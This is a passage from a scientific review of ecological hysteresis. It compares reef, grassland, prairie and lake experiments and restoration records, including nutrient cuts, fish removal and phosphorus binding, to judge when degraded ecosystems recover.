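Moorea is also the site of the most thorough reef experiments on hysteresis. Between 2007 and 2010, the island's outer reef lost almost all its coral, largely to an outbreak of coral-eating starfish. The coral recovered within years, and seaweed never took over. In the lagoon, some damaged patches of reef returned to coral while others nearby filled with *Turbinaria ornata*, a tough brown seaweed. Schmitt, Holbrook and colleagues investigated the difference in *Experimental support for alternative attractors on coral reefs* (2019).

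They bolted down small cages at both sites and cut holes of different sizes in the mesh. Larger holes let in more fish, which gave five levels of grazing from almost none to the natural level. Some cages started with closely cropped algal turf and others with adult *Turbinaria*. They left the cages in place for one to three years. Since *Turbinaria* lives for less than a year, the population had time to replace itself at least twice on the outer reef and five times in the lagoon.

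At both sites, keeping seaweed out took less grazing than getting rid of it. On the outer reef, the starting point affected the result only at the second-lowest level of grazing. Higher levels eliminated even established seaweed, and natural grazing was far above the second-lowest level. In the lagoon, cages that started with turf stayed almost free of seaweed at the three highest levels, but cages that started with *Turbinaria* kept some at every level. At the middle level they had 30 per cent as much seaweed as cages with the least grazing, and at the two highest levels they had 5 to 12 per cent as much.

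The two kinds of cage on the outer reef ran for different lengths of time, 36 months for turf and 12 for *Turbinaria*, which weakens the comparison because the fish had less time to remove established seaweed than new seaweed had to grow. The return threshold in the lagoon is also unknown, because cages can only reduce grazing and nobody tested a level above the natural one. Schmitt and colleagues infer that restoring the lagoon by grazing alone would require a disproportionately large and impractical increase, which fits their results, although they did not measure it.

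A second experiment tested removing the seaweed directly. The team chose 60 seaweed-covered patch reefs in the lagoon, each about 1 to 4 square metres, and left 15 of them alone. On another 15 they removed the adult *Turbinaria* but left plants under 3 centimetres, as a large swell would. On the remaining 30 they removed everything by hand, as a cyclone might. After 26 months, 13 of the 15 partly cleared reefs had gone back to seaweed, compared with only one of the 30 fully cleared reefs. The two groups still looked different after 37 months.

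Fish kept the cleared reefs clear by eating new seaweed. The team had put a small cage on half of these reefs, and inside the cages, which kept fish out, seaweed grew about 20 times as densely as on the open rock beside them. Video recordings showed that fish took about five times as many bites from the cleared reefs as from the overgrown ones. Young *Turbinaria* is palatable, but it settles close to its parents and can shelter beneath the tough adults. Removing all the plants left new arrivals without that shelter.

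This closely matches the dashed line in the earlier diagram. The effect of a single, complete clearing lasted at least three years without any change in grazing, while a weaker intervention failed. However, the cleared areas returned to cropped turf, which young corals can colonise, and not to coral itself. Schmitt and colleagues cite a shorter study of similar reefs in which about five times as many coral larvae settled where divers had removed all the *Turbinaria* as where they had left only the young plants. Settlement was low overall, so a return to full coral cover would take much longer than either experiment lasted.

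### Fertilised grassland in Minnesota and England

Two long experiments on nitrogen fertiliser appear to contradict each other. At Cedar Creek in Minnesota, researchers fertilised grassland plots for ten years, stopped on some of them, and followed the plants for another twenty. Forest Isbell and colleagues (2013) reported that plots given between 95 and 270 kilograms of nitrogen per hectare per year had lost much of their plant diversity by the time the additions stopped. Two decades later, these plots were still less diverse than unfertilised ones. Soil nitrate had fallen, but diversity at a given nitrate level was lower as nitrate fell than it had been as nitrate rose. Isbell and colleagues took this as evidence of an alternative, species-poor regime.

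At Park Grass, a hay meadow at Rothamsted in England, researchers have compared fertilisers since 1856. In 1989 they stopped applying nitrogen to parts of some plots. Jonathan Storkey and colleagues (2015) found that by 2012 these areas had regained much of their lost diversity, especially where the soil received lime. They saw no sign of an alternative regime except where the fertiliser had made the soil extremely acidic.

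A difference in waiting time cannot explain the contrast, because both teams followed the plants for about twenty years. The length of fertilisation doesn't explain it either, since the Park Grass plots recovered more despite having received fertiliser for far longer than the ten years at Cedar Creek.

Seed supply is a more promising explanation. Isbell and colleagues argued that seeds could reach the formerly fertilised land from species-rich plots close by at both sites, but seeds that arrive may not become plants. Christopher Clark and David Tilman (2010) ran a two-year experiment at Cedar Creek on land that had stopped receiving nitrogen. They tried every combination of adding seed, clearing away dead plant material, and adding carbon to reduce the nitrogen available to plants. Adding seed increased the number of species most, and clearing dead material also helped. If sowing brings species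 back without a further fall in nitrogen, at least part of the delay is due to a shortage of seedlings and not to a return threshold that the soil has yet to reach. Two years is too short to know whether the new plants would have lasted.

Haymaking could account for much of the rest. Workers at Park Grass cut the grass twice a year and take it away, which removes nitrogen, lets light reach the ground and leaves gaps for seedlings. Storkey and colleagues thought haymaking had probably helped the recovery and might explain why the wider countryside had not responded in the same way to cleaner air. At Cedar Creek, dead grass can build up and shade the soil. This explanation fits Clark and Tilman's result, but a comparison of two sites with different soils, climates and plants cannot prove it. Nitrogen pollution from the air also fell at Park Grass over the same period, so the pressure there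 dropped by more than the fertiliser alone. A direct test would make hay on half of the formerly fertilised plots at Cedar Creek and leave the other half uncut.

### Reversing the fires at Konza Prairie

At Konza Prairie in Kansas, frequent fire keeps the land grassy, and long gaps between fires let shrubs spread. Scott Collins and colleagues (2021) described an experiment that swapped the two treatments. Managers began burning two rarely burned areas every year and stopped burning two areas that had burned annually.

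Under annual fire, grass cover recovered quickly and the mix of species came to resemble that of land long burned every year. But the shrubs persisted, and fire only slowed their spread. Where burning stopped, shrubs increased, but the vegetation did not come to match that of land that had gone without frequent fire for much longer, partly because shrub seeds arrived late and by chance.

Collins and colleagues call this hysteresis because the outward and return paths differed. Whether it meets this report's stricter definition is still unclear. Established shrubs can resprout after fire and live for decades, so the remaining ones may eventually die out, as the shrubs in the dry grassland apparently did after 39 years without cattle. The distinction may matter little to a manager. Burning every year is already about as much fire as a prairie can carry, so managers can't burn more often, and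 faster results would require cutting or poisoning the shrubs.

### From small plots to whole ecosystems

A small plot depends heavily on its surroundings, which can make recovery look easier than it would be on a large scale. The batfish that cleared the reef came from the open water around a few overgrown patches. In Moorea, fish could concentrate on 30 cleared reefs because most of the lagoon did not need grazing. If divers cleared the whole lagoon, the same fish would have to cover far more rock, and each patch would get fewer bites. This dilution produces the fold in Mumby's reef model. It does not always occur, since Schmitt and colleagues point to several reefs where plant-eating fish increased rapidly after the coral died. Whether clearing a whole lagoon works therefore depends on how quickly the fish multiply, which an experiment on patches of 4 square metres cannot measure.

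Similarly, the grassland plots at Cedar Creek and Park Grass are close to other species-rich grassland, whereas a field in the middle of intensive farmland may not be. In the salt marsh, the bias could be in the opposite direction, because a fenced plot surrounded by bare, salty mud may be harder to recolonise than a large area with some living plants left in it.

Researchers can check small experiments against larger events. *Coral Reef Resilience, Tipping Points and the Strength of Herbivory* (2016) describes an earlier set of cages on Moorea's outer reef, again with holes of different sizes. The amount of grazing needed to control seaweed in the cages was consistent with what happened across the reef after the mass death of coral. In the lagoon, *Evaluating the precariousness of coral recovery* (Schmitt, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) found that reefs covered in *Turbinaria* stayed that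 way through several more generations of the seaweed. Both results support using the cages to judge which regimes can persist at today's level of grazing, but neither tests how an entire lagoon would respond to more fish.

Experiments on whole lakes and large areas of prairie avoid the problem of surroundings, but they have few replicates. The early halt in 2015 was tried once, in one lake, and Konza had two areas for each change in burning. The experiments also changed the pressure all at once. Nutrient additions at Peter Lake stopped completely, as did nitrogen additions at Cedar Creek, so neither experiment could show whether a smaller cut would have been enough. Measuring overshoot directly would require lowering the pressure on a whole ecosystem step by step until it recovered, and none of the field experiments described here did that.

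## Lakes where the nutrient supply was cut

Starting in the 1970s, many towns in Europe and North America removed phosphorus from their sewage, and lakes downstream lost much of their nutrient supply. Nobody designed these cuts as experiments, and other conditions often changed at the same time. But the cuts reduced the pressure on whole lakes, and scientists have monitored some of these lakes for decades, long enough to see how fish and plants responded as well as algae.

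### Lake Veluwe

Lake Veluwe was created in 1957, when Dutch engineers reclaimed land from a much larger lake and left a strip of water beside it. It covers about 30 square kilometres and averages 1.5 metres deep. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) traces its collapse and recovery through more than 30 years of monitoring.

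At first the lake bottom was visible everywhere, even in summer, and stoneworts, large algae that grow like rooted plants, covered about 60 per cent of it. Sewage works and streams from farmland then brought in more and more phosphorus. Some stoneworts were still growing in 1969, when the average summer phosphorus concentration had already passed 200 micrograms per litre. They disappeared soon afterwards, as did the zebra mussels, and *Planktothrix*, a thread-like blue-green alga, bloomed all year round.

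In 1979 the authorities cut the phosphorus supply from more than 3 grams per square metre of lake per year to about 1. They also began flushing the lake each winter with low-phosphorus water from neighbouring reclaimed land. Phosphorus and chlorophyll promptly fell to about a quarter of their peaks, but the water stayed murky. Algae had caused most of the murk in the early 1970s, but the main cause was now loose material that had built up on the bottom during the polluted years. Wind and bream, a bottom-feeding fish, kept stirring it up.

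*Planktothrix* lost its dominance in the mid-1980s, after a run of severe winters. The first stoneworts returned to the shallowest water around 1990, when phosphorus had fallen below 100 micrograms per litre. For several years the lake was clear above the stonewort beds and turbid everywhere else. Then commercial fishing removed about 30 kilograms of bream per hectare per year between 1993 and 1998, and the stock fell from 120 kilograms per hectare to 40. Stoneworts spread into deeper water, zebra mussels returned, and from 1996 the whole lake was clear, 17 years after the nutrient cut.

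The mussels probably did more to strengthen the recovery than to start it. Noordhuis, van Zuidam and colleagues (2015), in *Further improvements in water quality of the Dutch Borderlakes*, calculated that the mussels could filter 19 per cent of the lake's water per day. But when managers tried to reintroduce mussels in 1990, while bream were still plentiful, the mussels did not survive. Bream disturb mussels directly and cover them in silt.

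Stoneworts vanished above 200 micrograms of phosphorus and returned below 100, which makes the overshoot at least 50 per cent. That figure is rough and could be too high or too low, because nobody measured the lake's phosphorus or mapped its stoneworts before 1969. Ibelings and colleagues estimated the earlier phosphorus levels from another measure of water quality, and the stonewort cover from counts of the birds that eat stoneworts. By these estimates, stoneworts already covered only 10 per cent of the lake in 1967, at about 170 micrograms. If the collapse threshold was 170 and the last stoneworts were slow to die, the overshoot was closer to 40 per cent.

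However, the 100-microgram level applies only to the first stoneworts in the shallows. The rest of the lake cleared after fishermen had removed most of the bream, so the lake did not recover unaided. Ibelings and colleagues doubt that stoneworts would have reached the deepest parts with 120 kilograms of bream per hectare. Without the fishing, phosphorus might have had to fall much further, though nobody knows how far.

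Hysteresis is still the best explanation for Lake Veluwe's stalled recovery in the 1980s. Phosphorus in the water had fallen, so the delay was not simply due to phosphorus still being released from the sediment. The turbid regime sustained itself because stirred-up mud kept plants from growing back. The reduced phosphorus supply also fits this explanation. It was 1 gram per square metre per year, or about 2.7 milligrams per square metre per day, which is within the range where the full ecosystem model described earlier allows both regimes. The model's thresholds do not transfer exactly to a real lake, but Lake Veluwe behaved as if it had entered this range and then needed a further disturbance to become clear.

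Neighbouring Lake Wolderwijd gives one reason to doubt this, though. Managers there had reduced large bream to below 30 kilograms per hectare by 1991, but the water soon turned murky again. It cleared for good in 1996, the same year as Lake Veluwe, after a severe and very dry winter. A small bream stock may therefore have been necessary but not sufficient. Stoneworts spread fastest in Lake Veluwe in 1996 and 1997, when nitrogen was unusually low, so part of the delay could be because this second nutrient had not yet fallen far enough. Ibelings and colleagues accept that field data alone cannot prove what caused the changes, or even that the lake had alternative stable states.

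One lake's return threshold is a poor guide to another's, even within the same chain of lakes. Lake Eem, in the same chain as Lake Veluwe, had twice as much phosphorus in the 1970s. It became clear around 2010, at nutrient levels still considerably higher than those at which Lake Veluwe had cleared. Noordhuis and colleagues attribute the change to a fall in bream and the arrival of the quagga mussel, an invasive relative of the zebra mussel. They expect the lake to stay clear only as long as the mussels remain abundant. Lake Eem has thread-like algae growing in its clear water instead of stonewort meadows. None of the three explanations in the opening section describes this case well, because a new species made clear water possible at a phosphorus level that had previously ruled it out.

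### Why phosphorus takes 10 to 15 years to settle

Flushing and water chemistry kept internal loading small in Lake Veluwe, but in many other lakes internal loading is the main cause of delayed recovery. *Lake responses to reduced nutrient loading* (Jeppesen, Søndergaard and colleagues, 2005) provides the broadest evidence. It compares 22 shallow and 13 deep lakes whose phosphorus supply began to fall, typically in the 1970s or 1980s. Scientists who worked on each lake filled in a questionnaire and supplied measurements from when the phosphorus supply was greatest and from every fifth year after that. The records ran for 5 to 35 years, averaging 16. People had also removed substantial numbers of fish from only three of the lakes, including Lake Veluwe.

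To judge when the phosphorus in a lake had caught up with the smaller supply, they used a standard formula:

P = Pᵢₙ/(1 + √T)

Here P is the phosphorus concentration in the lake, Pᵢₙ is the average concentration in the inflow, and T is the number of years that water stays in the lake. A lake that replaces its water once a year should settle at half the concentration of its inflow. For the first 5 to 10 years after the cut, lakes typically held more phosphorus than the formula predicts. After 10 to 15 years, most were close to the predicted level.

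Slow dilution cannot explain such a long wait. If nothing replaces the surplus phosphorus, a well-mixed lake loses 95 per cent of it in three times the average time that water stays in the lake. Water stays about two months in Müggelsee, a lake in Berlin, so most of the surplus should have gone in about six months.

The extra phosphorus comes from the lake bottom. Iron in the mud releases phosphorus when oxygen runs out, and bacteria release more as they break down the dead algae that sank during the polluted years. The bacteria work faster in warm water, so shallow lakes improve first in spring and autumn, and only later in summer. The release continues until the outflow has carried the surplus away or newer sediment has buried it. Little nitrogen builds up in the mud, because bacteria turn the surplus into gas. Lakes usually responded to a cut in nitrogen within five years.

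Lakes that replace their water quickly settled only slightly sooner than the rest. Jeppesen and colleagues suggest that many of them had received more pollution in the past, and that the extra phosphorus in their sediment offset the benefit of faster flushing.

The outcomes varied enormously, as a few of the 35 lakes show:

| Lake | Years that water stays | Summer phosphorus at peak supply (micrograms per litre) | At the end of the record | Change |
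|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veluwe, Netherlands | 0.14 | 528 | 44 | −92% |
| Constance, Germany, Austria and Switzerland | 4.4 | 87 | 13 | −85% |
| Eem, Netherlands | 0.05 | 1,210 | 210 | −83% |
| Gundsømagle, Denmark | 0.08 | 1,176 | 513 | −56% |
| Müggelsee, Germany | 0.17 | 162 | 149 | −8% |
| Balaton, Hungary | 4.7 | 98 | 136 | +39% |

Lake Gundsømagle lost more than half its phosphorus and still had nearly 12 times as much as Lake Veluwe ended up with. If it stays green, the remaining phosphorus is enough to explain why, without hysteresis. In Lake Balaton, the phosphorus in the water had not fallen at all by the end of the record. Percentage cuts alone are a poor measure of effort, because phosphorus in a badly polluted lake can fall by a large percentage and remain far above any plausible return threshold.

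Summer chlorophyll, a measure of algae, fell in about 70 per cent of the lakes, and the water became clearer in about 80 per cent. The fish also changed, which many ecologists had not expected, because bream and carp live long and might have dominated a lake for decades. Total fish stocks fell in 82 per cent of the lakes with data, the share of predatory fish rose in 80 per cent, and the main changes usually came within 10 years. Jeppesen and colleagues therefore question how often managers need to remove fish. But much of the fish data comes from commercial and anglers' catches, which also depend on how much people fish.

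Plants responded least predictably. Only 15 lakes had data on plant abundance, which increased in eight, did not change in four and fell in three. In several lakes the water cleared but the plants did not spread, possibly because there were no seeds or because waterbirds ate the new growth, and a further cut in phosphorus would not solve either problem.

The questionnaire also asked whether plants had followed a different pattern during recovery than they had as nutrients rose. Respondents said yes for four lakes and no for four. The answer for Lake Veluwe was no, although Ibelings and colleagues later reported a clear difference in the phosphorus levels. The question may have been too vague, since "pattern" could mean the order in which species came back, and even a yes would not show whether the cause was hysteresis or lag.

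Lag is enough to explain the first 10 to 15 years of delay in most of the 35 lakes, and in a sizeable minority the phosphorus had not fallen far enough. Hysteresis may also have delayed recovery in some lakes, but measurements taken every five years, in most cases starting after the lake had collapsed, could not have detected it.

### Two lakes in Berlin

Müggelsee is 4.9 metres deep on average. Hilt, Köhler and colleagues assembled about 100 years of records of its underwater plants in *Clear, crashing, turbid and back* (2013). Around 1900 the lake had roughly 24 species. For the next 70 years the water was clear in spring but full of algae by late summer, and the number of species gradually dropped to five. From about 1970 algae dominated all year.

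The lake's nutrient supply halved from 1990, and the water immediately became clear again in spring. The timing is well documented because *Long-term response of a shallow, moderately flushed lake to reduced external phosphorus* (Köhler, Hilt and colleagues, 2005) uses measurements taken every week or two from 1979 to 2003. The plants took much longer to recover. They spread from a few stands that had survived in very shallow water, and by 2011 there were 25 species, growing at depths of up to 3.2 metres.

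Most of this record looks like a delayed response to the cut in phosphorus. The supply fell by 69 per cent over 37 years, but the concentration in the lake stayed high for about two decades because the sediment released so much each summer. The summer algae persisted while phosphorus was still high, so their persistence is no evidence about a return threshold. As it recovered, the lake also passed through the same intermediate stage as during its decline, with clear water in spring and green water in summer.

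The plants' recovery also lagged. Genetic tests on the most common species, a pondweed, showed that the newer stands contained only a few of the genetic types found in the shallows. The pondweed had evidently spread mainly by tubers instead of seeds, which slowed its return, as did grazing and films of algae on its leaves. Even so, the lake regained in 21 years as many species as it had lost in about 70. There may still have been a small amount of hysteresis, because Hilt and colleagues do not compare the phosphorus levels at which plants disappeared and came back.

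Lake Tegel, on the other side of Berlin, is deeper and was far more polluted. It had received sewage since the late nineteenth century, and by 1984 its water contained about 700 micrograms of phosphorus per litre. That year the city opened a plant to strip phosphorus from the main inflow. The plant cut the phosphorus supply from that inflow more than tenfold within a year and eventually 40-fold. The treated water replaced the lake's whole volume three or four times a year.

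At that rate, dilution should have brought the lake down to 30 micrograms by 1989, but it took until 1994. Some of the excess phosphorus came from the sediment in the early years, and much of it from the River Havel, which meets the lake at its far end and kept pushing in untreated water. The clean-up plant treated only the main inflow, so part of the delay was due to an incomplete cut in the supply.

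The algae changed abruptly between 1993 and 1994: as average summer phosphorus fell from 44 to 29 micrograms, the amount of algae halved and blue-green algae lost their dominance. Above about 45 micrograms, the algae's summer abundance had not depended on phosphorus, because they were short of light. A jump like this can occur without a fold, though it can look like one, if another resource had been limiting the algae until then.

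Between 1997 and 2002 the city's operators treated less water to save money, more water from the Havel flowed in, and summer phosphorus rose again to as much as 65 micrograms. Algae increased, but not to the amounts seen at the same phosphorus levels before 1994. The main blue-green alga, *Microcystis*, spends the winter on the lake bed, and a few clear years may have left too few survivors to start a full bloom. The lag helped the managers this time, but the episode still delayed the recovery by about five years.

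Plants returned 20 to 25 years after the nutrient supply was cut. They grew to an average maximum depth of 0.5 metres in 1988, 2.2 metres in 2007 and 6.4 metres in 2016. The sediment also began to retain more phosphorus. As fewer dead algae sank to the bottom, more phosphorus combined with iron to form vivianite, a mineral that holds phosphorus even without oxygen.

One attempt to control the sediment directly probably backfired. The operators had pumped air into the deep water since 1980 and continued after 1984, hoping that oxygen would keep phosphorus bound to iron. But the aerators also warmed the bottom, which made dead algae decay faster and release more phosphorus.

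Lag and an incomplete early cut are enough to explain Lake Tegel's delayed recovery, but the lake may still have had hysteresis. Its plants disappeared long before anyone measured phosphorus there, so the level at which they collapsed is unknown and can't be compared with the level at which they returned. And a 40-fold cut in the main supply, followed by decades of flushing, would probably bring a lake below its return threshold even if that threshold were very low. Few towns could copy the method, because it requires one dominant inflow and plenty of clean water.

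### Lake Constance and clockwise hysteresis

Some deep lakes are in better condition during recovery than they were at the same phosphorus level during decline. On a graph with phosphorus on the horizontal axis and algae on the vertical axis, these lakes trace a clockwise loop, while a lake with ordinary hysteresis traces an anticlockwise one. Milan, Albrecht and colleagues (2022), in *Clockwise hysteresis of diatoms in response to nutrient dynamics during eutrophication*, propose that deep lakes with enough oxygen in their bottom water tend to follow the clockwise pattern.

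Their evidence comes from Lake Constance, which is up to 251 metres deep. Its winter phosphorus rose from under 10 micrograms per litre in the early 1950s to 87 in the late 1970s, and was back at 10 or less in the 2000s. They dated the lake's sediment by the layers left by known floods and used it to reconstruct the past mix of diatoms, algae whose glassy shells last for centuries in mud. The mix of species changed rapidly as phosphorus rose, then stopped changing once winter phosphorus reached 30 to 40 micrograms per litre. It began to shift back almost as soon as phosphorus fell from its peak. By 2010 it resembled the mix of the early 1950s, but not that of the 1920s, when the lake probably contained even less phosphorus.

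The location of the phosphorus explains this. Untreated sewage entered near the surface all year round and fed the algae straight away, while the concentration across the lake's enormous volume rose slowly. When treatment plants opened, the surface supply dropped quickly, but the deep water still held the phosphorus it had accumulated. Summer measurements of the top 20 metres support this. When winter phosphorus was between 35 and 75 micrograms, the surface water had on average 5.7 micrograms more during the lake's decline than at the same winter level during its recovery.

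That is not hysteresis by this report's definition, because the return threshold was not lower than the collapse threshold. Much of the loop might also disappear if the graph showed the supply to the surface water instead of the winter concentration. The case is still a useful warning that the apparent size and even the direction of a gap can depend heavily on which variable is plotted as the pressure.

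It also shows that a lake can recover slowly even when it responds promptly to falling phosphorus. The diatoms shifted to their polluted state in about a decade and took some 25 years to return, mainly because phosphorus took that long to fall.

### Warming during recovery

Most of these lakes warmed while they were recovering, and the warming could have created a false gap between the two paths. Air temperature at Lake Constance rose by roughly 2°C over a century. Milan and colleagues tested this with eight statistical models of the diatom record. Models in which the diatoms responded differently to phosphorus before and after 1980 fitted far better than models in which temperature accounted for the difference. The result held when the team reshuffled the dates of the sediment layers 999 times to allow for errors.

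Warming is more likely to interfere in shallow lakes. Jeppesen and colleagues expected it to hinder recovery by releasing more phosphorus from sediment and prolonging blooms of blue-green algae. They concluded in 2005 that nutrient cuts had a larger effect than climate in their lakes overall. In Võrtsjärv in Estonia, however, chlorophyll rose despite a smaller phosphorus supply, and local researchers blamed warmer weather. Phosphorus in the water also rose slightly, so the warmer weather may have released it from the sediment, or the cut in supply may have been too small.

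Extra release from the sediment would affect the thresholds as well as the timing. In the lake equation, a higher release rate lowers b, which lowers the return threshold. A phosphorus target that was low enough to restore a shallow lake in the 1990s might therefore be too high for the same lake today. The evidence on this is old, since the Lake Constance core ends in 2010 and the 35-lake comparison ends several years earlier.

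## Lakes where managers removed fish or bound phosphorus

Phosphorus levels often take 10 to 15 years to stabilize after a nutrient cut, and some lakes stay green even then. Since the 1980s, managers in northern Europe and North America have therefore treated many green lakes directly, most often by removing fish. If a lake is between its two thresholds, a single large removal should clear it permanently, so these projects also test whether one intervention is enough.

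### How removing fish clears the water

Bream and roach make up most of the fish in many green lakes in northern Europe. Roach eat water fleas, which eat algae, so netting most of the roach lets more water fleas survive and eat more of the algae. Bream stir up the bottom as they feed, so removing them keeps mud and its phosphorus out of the water. Both changes let light reach the bottom, where plants can grow again.

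Predatory fish can then help keep roach numbers down. Bernes, Carpenter and colleagues (2015), in *What is the influence of a reduction of planktivorous and benthivorous fish*, describe how competition from roach and bream can stop young predators, such as perch, from growing large enough to eat other fish. Murky water also makes it harder for predators to hunt by sight. Removing roach and bream eases both problems.

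Some managers add pike or other predators instead of netting fish. The review by Bernes and colleagues covers 128 biomanipulations in 123 lakes, 26 of which relied on stocking alone. On average, stocking alone had no significant effect on water clarity or chlorophyll. One reason may be that the predators have to hunt in murky water.

### How much fish, and how fast

Removing small amounts of fish has little effect on a lake. *Lake Restoration by Fish Removal* (Søndergaard, Liboriussen and colleagues, 2008) compared 36 Danish lakes where managers had removed between 41 and 1,360 kilograms of fish per hectare. In nine of the lakes, they removed less than about 200 kilograms per hectare within three years, and the only significant change was a drop in chlorophyll in the first year. In the other 27, they removed an average of 410 kilograms per hectare. Chlorophyll and suspended matter typically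 fell to between 50 and 70 per cent of their earlier levels, and the water became almost twice as clear. Nutrients were falling in Danish lakes generally at the time, so the researchers used ten untreated lakes to correct for that trend.

The 200-kilogram line is a rule of thumb that Søndergaard and colleagues based on earlier European projects and call arbitrary. Many crews also kept fishing after the third year. The review by Bernes and colleagues suggests that the weight of fish removed is, by itself, a poor guide to whether the water will clear. Crews removed an average of 233 kilograms per hectare from lakes where the water became significantly clearer and 251 from lakes where it did not.

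The share of the stock removed may matter more than the weight removed. Crews had removed 56 per cent of the stock in the lakes that cleared and 40 per cent in those that did not. They had removed 78 per cent in the lakes where chlorophyll improved and 58 per cent in the rest. These differences are within the margin of error, but the share is a more sensible measure of the intervention because nutrient-rich lakes hold more fish. Lake Veluwe started with only 120 kilograms of bream per hectare, so crews could not have met a target of 200 kilograms per hectare for bream there.

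The speed of removal matters because the surviving fish breed. Roach breed successfully in most years in Danish lakes, and their young have more food when there are fewer adults. A crew that takes a modest share each year may remove little more than the population replaces. Bernes and colleagues found that chlorophyll fell less after fish removal in larger lakes, possibly because crews cannot catch as large a share of the fish there.

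### How long the water stayed clear

In the first three years after treatment, the lakes with the best data in the review were on average 0.47 metres clearer than before, measured by the depth at which a white disc disappears from view. Chlorophyll was 33 micrograms per litre lower. From the fourth year on, the improvements were at most barely statistically significant. This does not show that they had faded, because the average improvement had not visibly shrunk by the seventh year, though far fewer lakes had data by then.

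Two biases probably make these treatments look more successful than they were. When a lake turned green again, managers often repeated the treatment, and Bernes and colleagues stopped following the lake once they did. Lakes with long records are therefore disproportionately those where the treatment lasted. Less precise studies also tended to report larger effects, as would happen if disappointing projects often went unpublished.

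In the Danish comparison, most improvements were significant for six to eight years, but after about ten years most measures were returning to their earlier levels. The improvement in clarity lasted longest, apparently because the total weight of bream stayed low and their digging stirred up less mud. Roach recovered and water fleas became scarce again, so the benefit from more grazing on algae ended sooner.

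Søndergaard, Jeppesen and colleagues (*Lake restoration*, 2007) found a similar result across more than 70 projects in Denmark and the Netherlands. More than half of the fish removals brought large improvements within a few years. Only a few lakes had long records, and most of these lakes were turbid again within ten years.

The plant survey in *Response of Submerged Macrophyte Communities to External and Internal Restoration Measures* (Hilt and colleagues, 2018) includes 28 lakes that people had treated directly or that had lost their fish naturally, for example in a severe winter. Four reached lasting clear water with a varied plant community. At least ten turned turbid again and lost their plants, and the long-term outcome of several others is unknown. The team chose lakes that had shown at least some recovery, so the success rate among all treated lakes could be even lower.

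Some of the histories in the survey show how varied the outcomes were:

| Lake | Treatment | Clear period | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwemlust, Netherlands (1.5 hectares) | Drained and emptied of fish, 1987 | 1988–1996 | Turbid from 1997, second fish removal in 1999 |
| Schwandter See, Germany (16.5 hectares) | Aluminium, 2002 | 2003–2010 | Turbid from 2011, after carp stocking |
| Schloßsee Buggenhagen, Germany (10 hectares) | Dredging, 1997 | From 1998 | Turbid in 2003, plants back by 2006 |
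| Herrenwieser Weiher, Germany (7 hectares) | Drained and emptied of fish, some sediment removed, 2001 | 2002 | Turbid from 2003, after illegal carp stocking |
| Ormesby Great Broad, England (40 hectares) | Fish removal, 1995 | 1995–2010 | No relapse recorded |
| Cockshoot Broad, England (5.5 hectares) | Sediment removal, three rounds of fish removal between 1989 and 2008 | 1990–2012 | No relapse recorded |
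| Loenderveense Plas, Netherlands (270 hectares) | Removal of 95 per cent of the fish, 2004–2005 | From 2005 | No relapse recorded |

Two of these relapses followed the release of carp, which dig in the mud as bream do. These two cases show that a clear lake was vulnerable to a new shock, but not that the original treatment would have failed without the carp.

### Two lakes that stayed clear

The fourth success in the survey is Lake Wolderwijd, which covers 26.5 square kilometres. Managers flushed it with nutrient-poor water from 1982 to 1989 and began removing fish in 1990. Stoneworts were growing there by 1992 and gradually spread. But the lake cleared for good only after the severe winter of 1996, so fish removal alone does not explain the recovery.

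Lake Wingra, a shallow lake in Madison, Wisconsin, is a clearer case of a single intervention with a lasting effect. *Long-Term Stability of Macrophyte Dominance Triggered by Common Carp Removal* compares 12 years of data before the removal with 17 years after it, ending in 2024. Summer water clarity rose abruptly, and aquatic plants became and remained dominant. According to the paper, the few long studies of other lakes rarely found clear water lasting more than 5 to 10 years.

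### Lake Væng, cleared twice

Lake Væng in Denmark covers 16 hectares and is about a metre deep. In 1981 the authorities diverted a village's sewage away from the lake, which they expected to cut its phosphorus supply from 4 to 1.5 grams per square metre per year. Five years later the lake was still green, and a white disc lowered into the water disappeared from view at less than a metre.

*Repeated Fish Removal to Restore Lakes* (Søndergaard, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2017) covers the next 30 years. Between 1986 and 1988, crews removed 4 tonnes of fish (about 250 kilograms per hectare), an estimated 50 to 70 per cent of the roach and bream. Chlorophyll fell from 76 micrograms per litre in 1986 to 9 in 1991. Plants, mostly Canadian waterweed, spread from almost nothing to more than 80 per cent of the lake bottom.

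The clear water was unstable from early on. Plant cover dropped below 20 per cent in 1992 and 1993, recovered, and collapsed again in 1997. Over about ten years, the number of fish in each survey net rose from under 100 to between 300 and 600. By 2006 chlorophyll was back up to 85 micrograms.

Crews fished the lake again from 2007 to 2009 and took out 2.8 tonnes, 30 per cent less than the first time. The water cleared just as well. Plants covered 64 to 75 per cent of the bottom from 2010 to 2015, with more species than after the first removal. A second removal may need less effort because the already plentiful small perch can grow large enough to eat roach once there are fewer roach. One lake is weak evidence for this, and nobody could measure whether the lake held fewer fish before the second removal than before the first.

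The researchers still expect Lake Væng to turn green again. Groundwater supplies about 70 per cent of its water and brings in an estimated 1.3 to 1.8 grams of phosphorus per square metre of lake per year. The recommended maximum for lasting success in shallow lakes is 0.6 to 0.8 grams. Algal remains in the sediment suggest that the lake has been rich in phosphorus for centuries, so keeping the water clear may require a lower supply than the lake has had in all that time.

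Each clear period may also make the next relapse worse, because the sediment retains more phosphorus while plants dominate and can release it if the lake turns green again. Several other lakes have alternated repeatedly between clear and turbid water, so a relapse may be part of a slow cycle driven by the plants and sediment, even if nothing outside the lake has changed.

### Binding phosphorus, dredging and draining

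Chemical treatments target internal loading. Aluminium binds phosphorus in the water and sinks with it, then binds more phosphorus that the mud releases. Unlike iron, aluminium does not release phosphorus when oxygen runs out. Clay containing the metal lanthanum works similarly. In Schwandter See in Germany, the water stayed clear for about eight years after an aluminium treatment, and plants spread across the entire bottom. In Möllener See, another German lake, stoneworts appeared three years after a treatment in 2006, but the later outcome is unknown.

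Some recent projects combine chemicals with fish removal. At Lyngsø, a 9.6-hectare Danish lake, managers removed 70 per cent of the fish and added lanthanum clay. *Pelagic niche shift by fishes following restorations of a eutrophic lake* (2024) reports that nutrient levels fell. Because the lake received both treatments, the result cannot show how much each contributed.

Dredging removes the stored phosphorus altogether, but Bernes and colleagues describe it as very expensive and far from reliable. Managers of the Swedish lake Finjasjön began cutting its nutrient supply in 1970 and dredged it in 1987, leaving the fish in place. The lake stayed turbid until 1994, two years after they started removing fish. Managers dredged Cromes Broad in England in 1988 and again in 2004.

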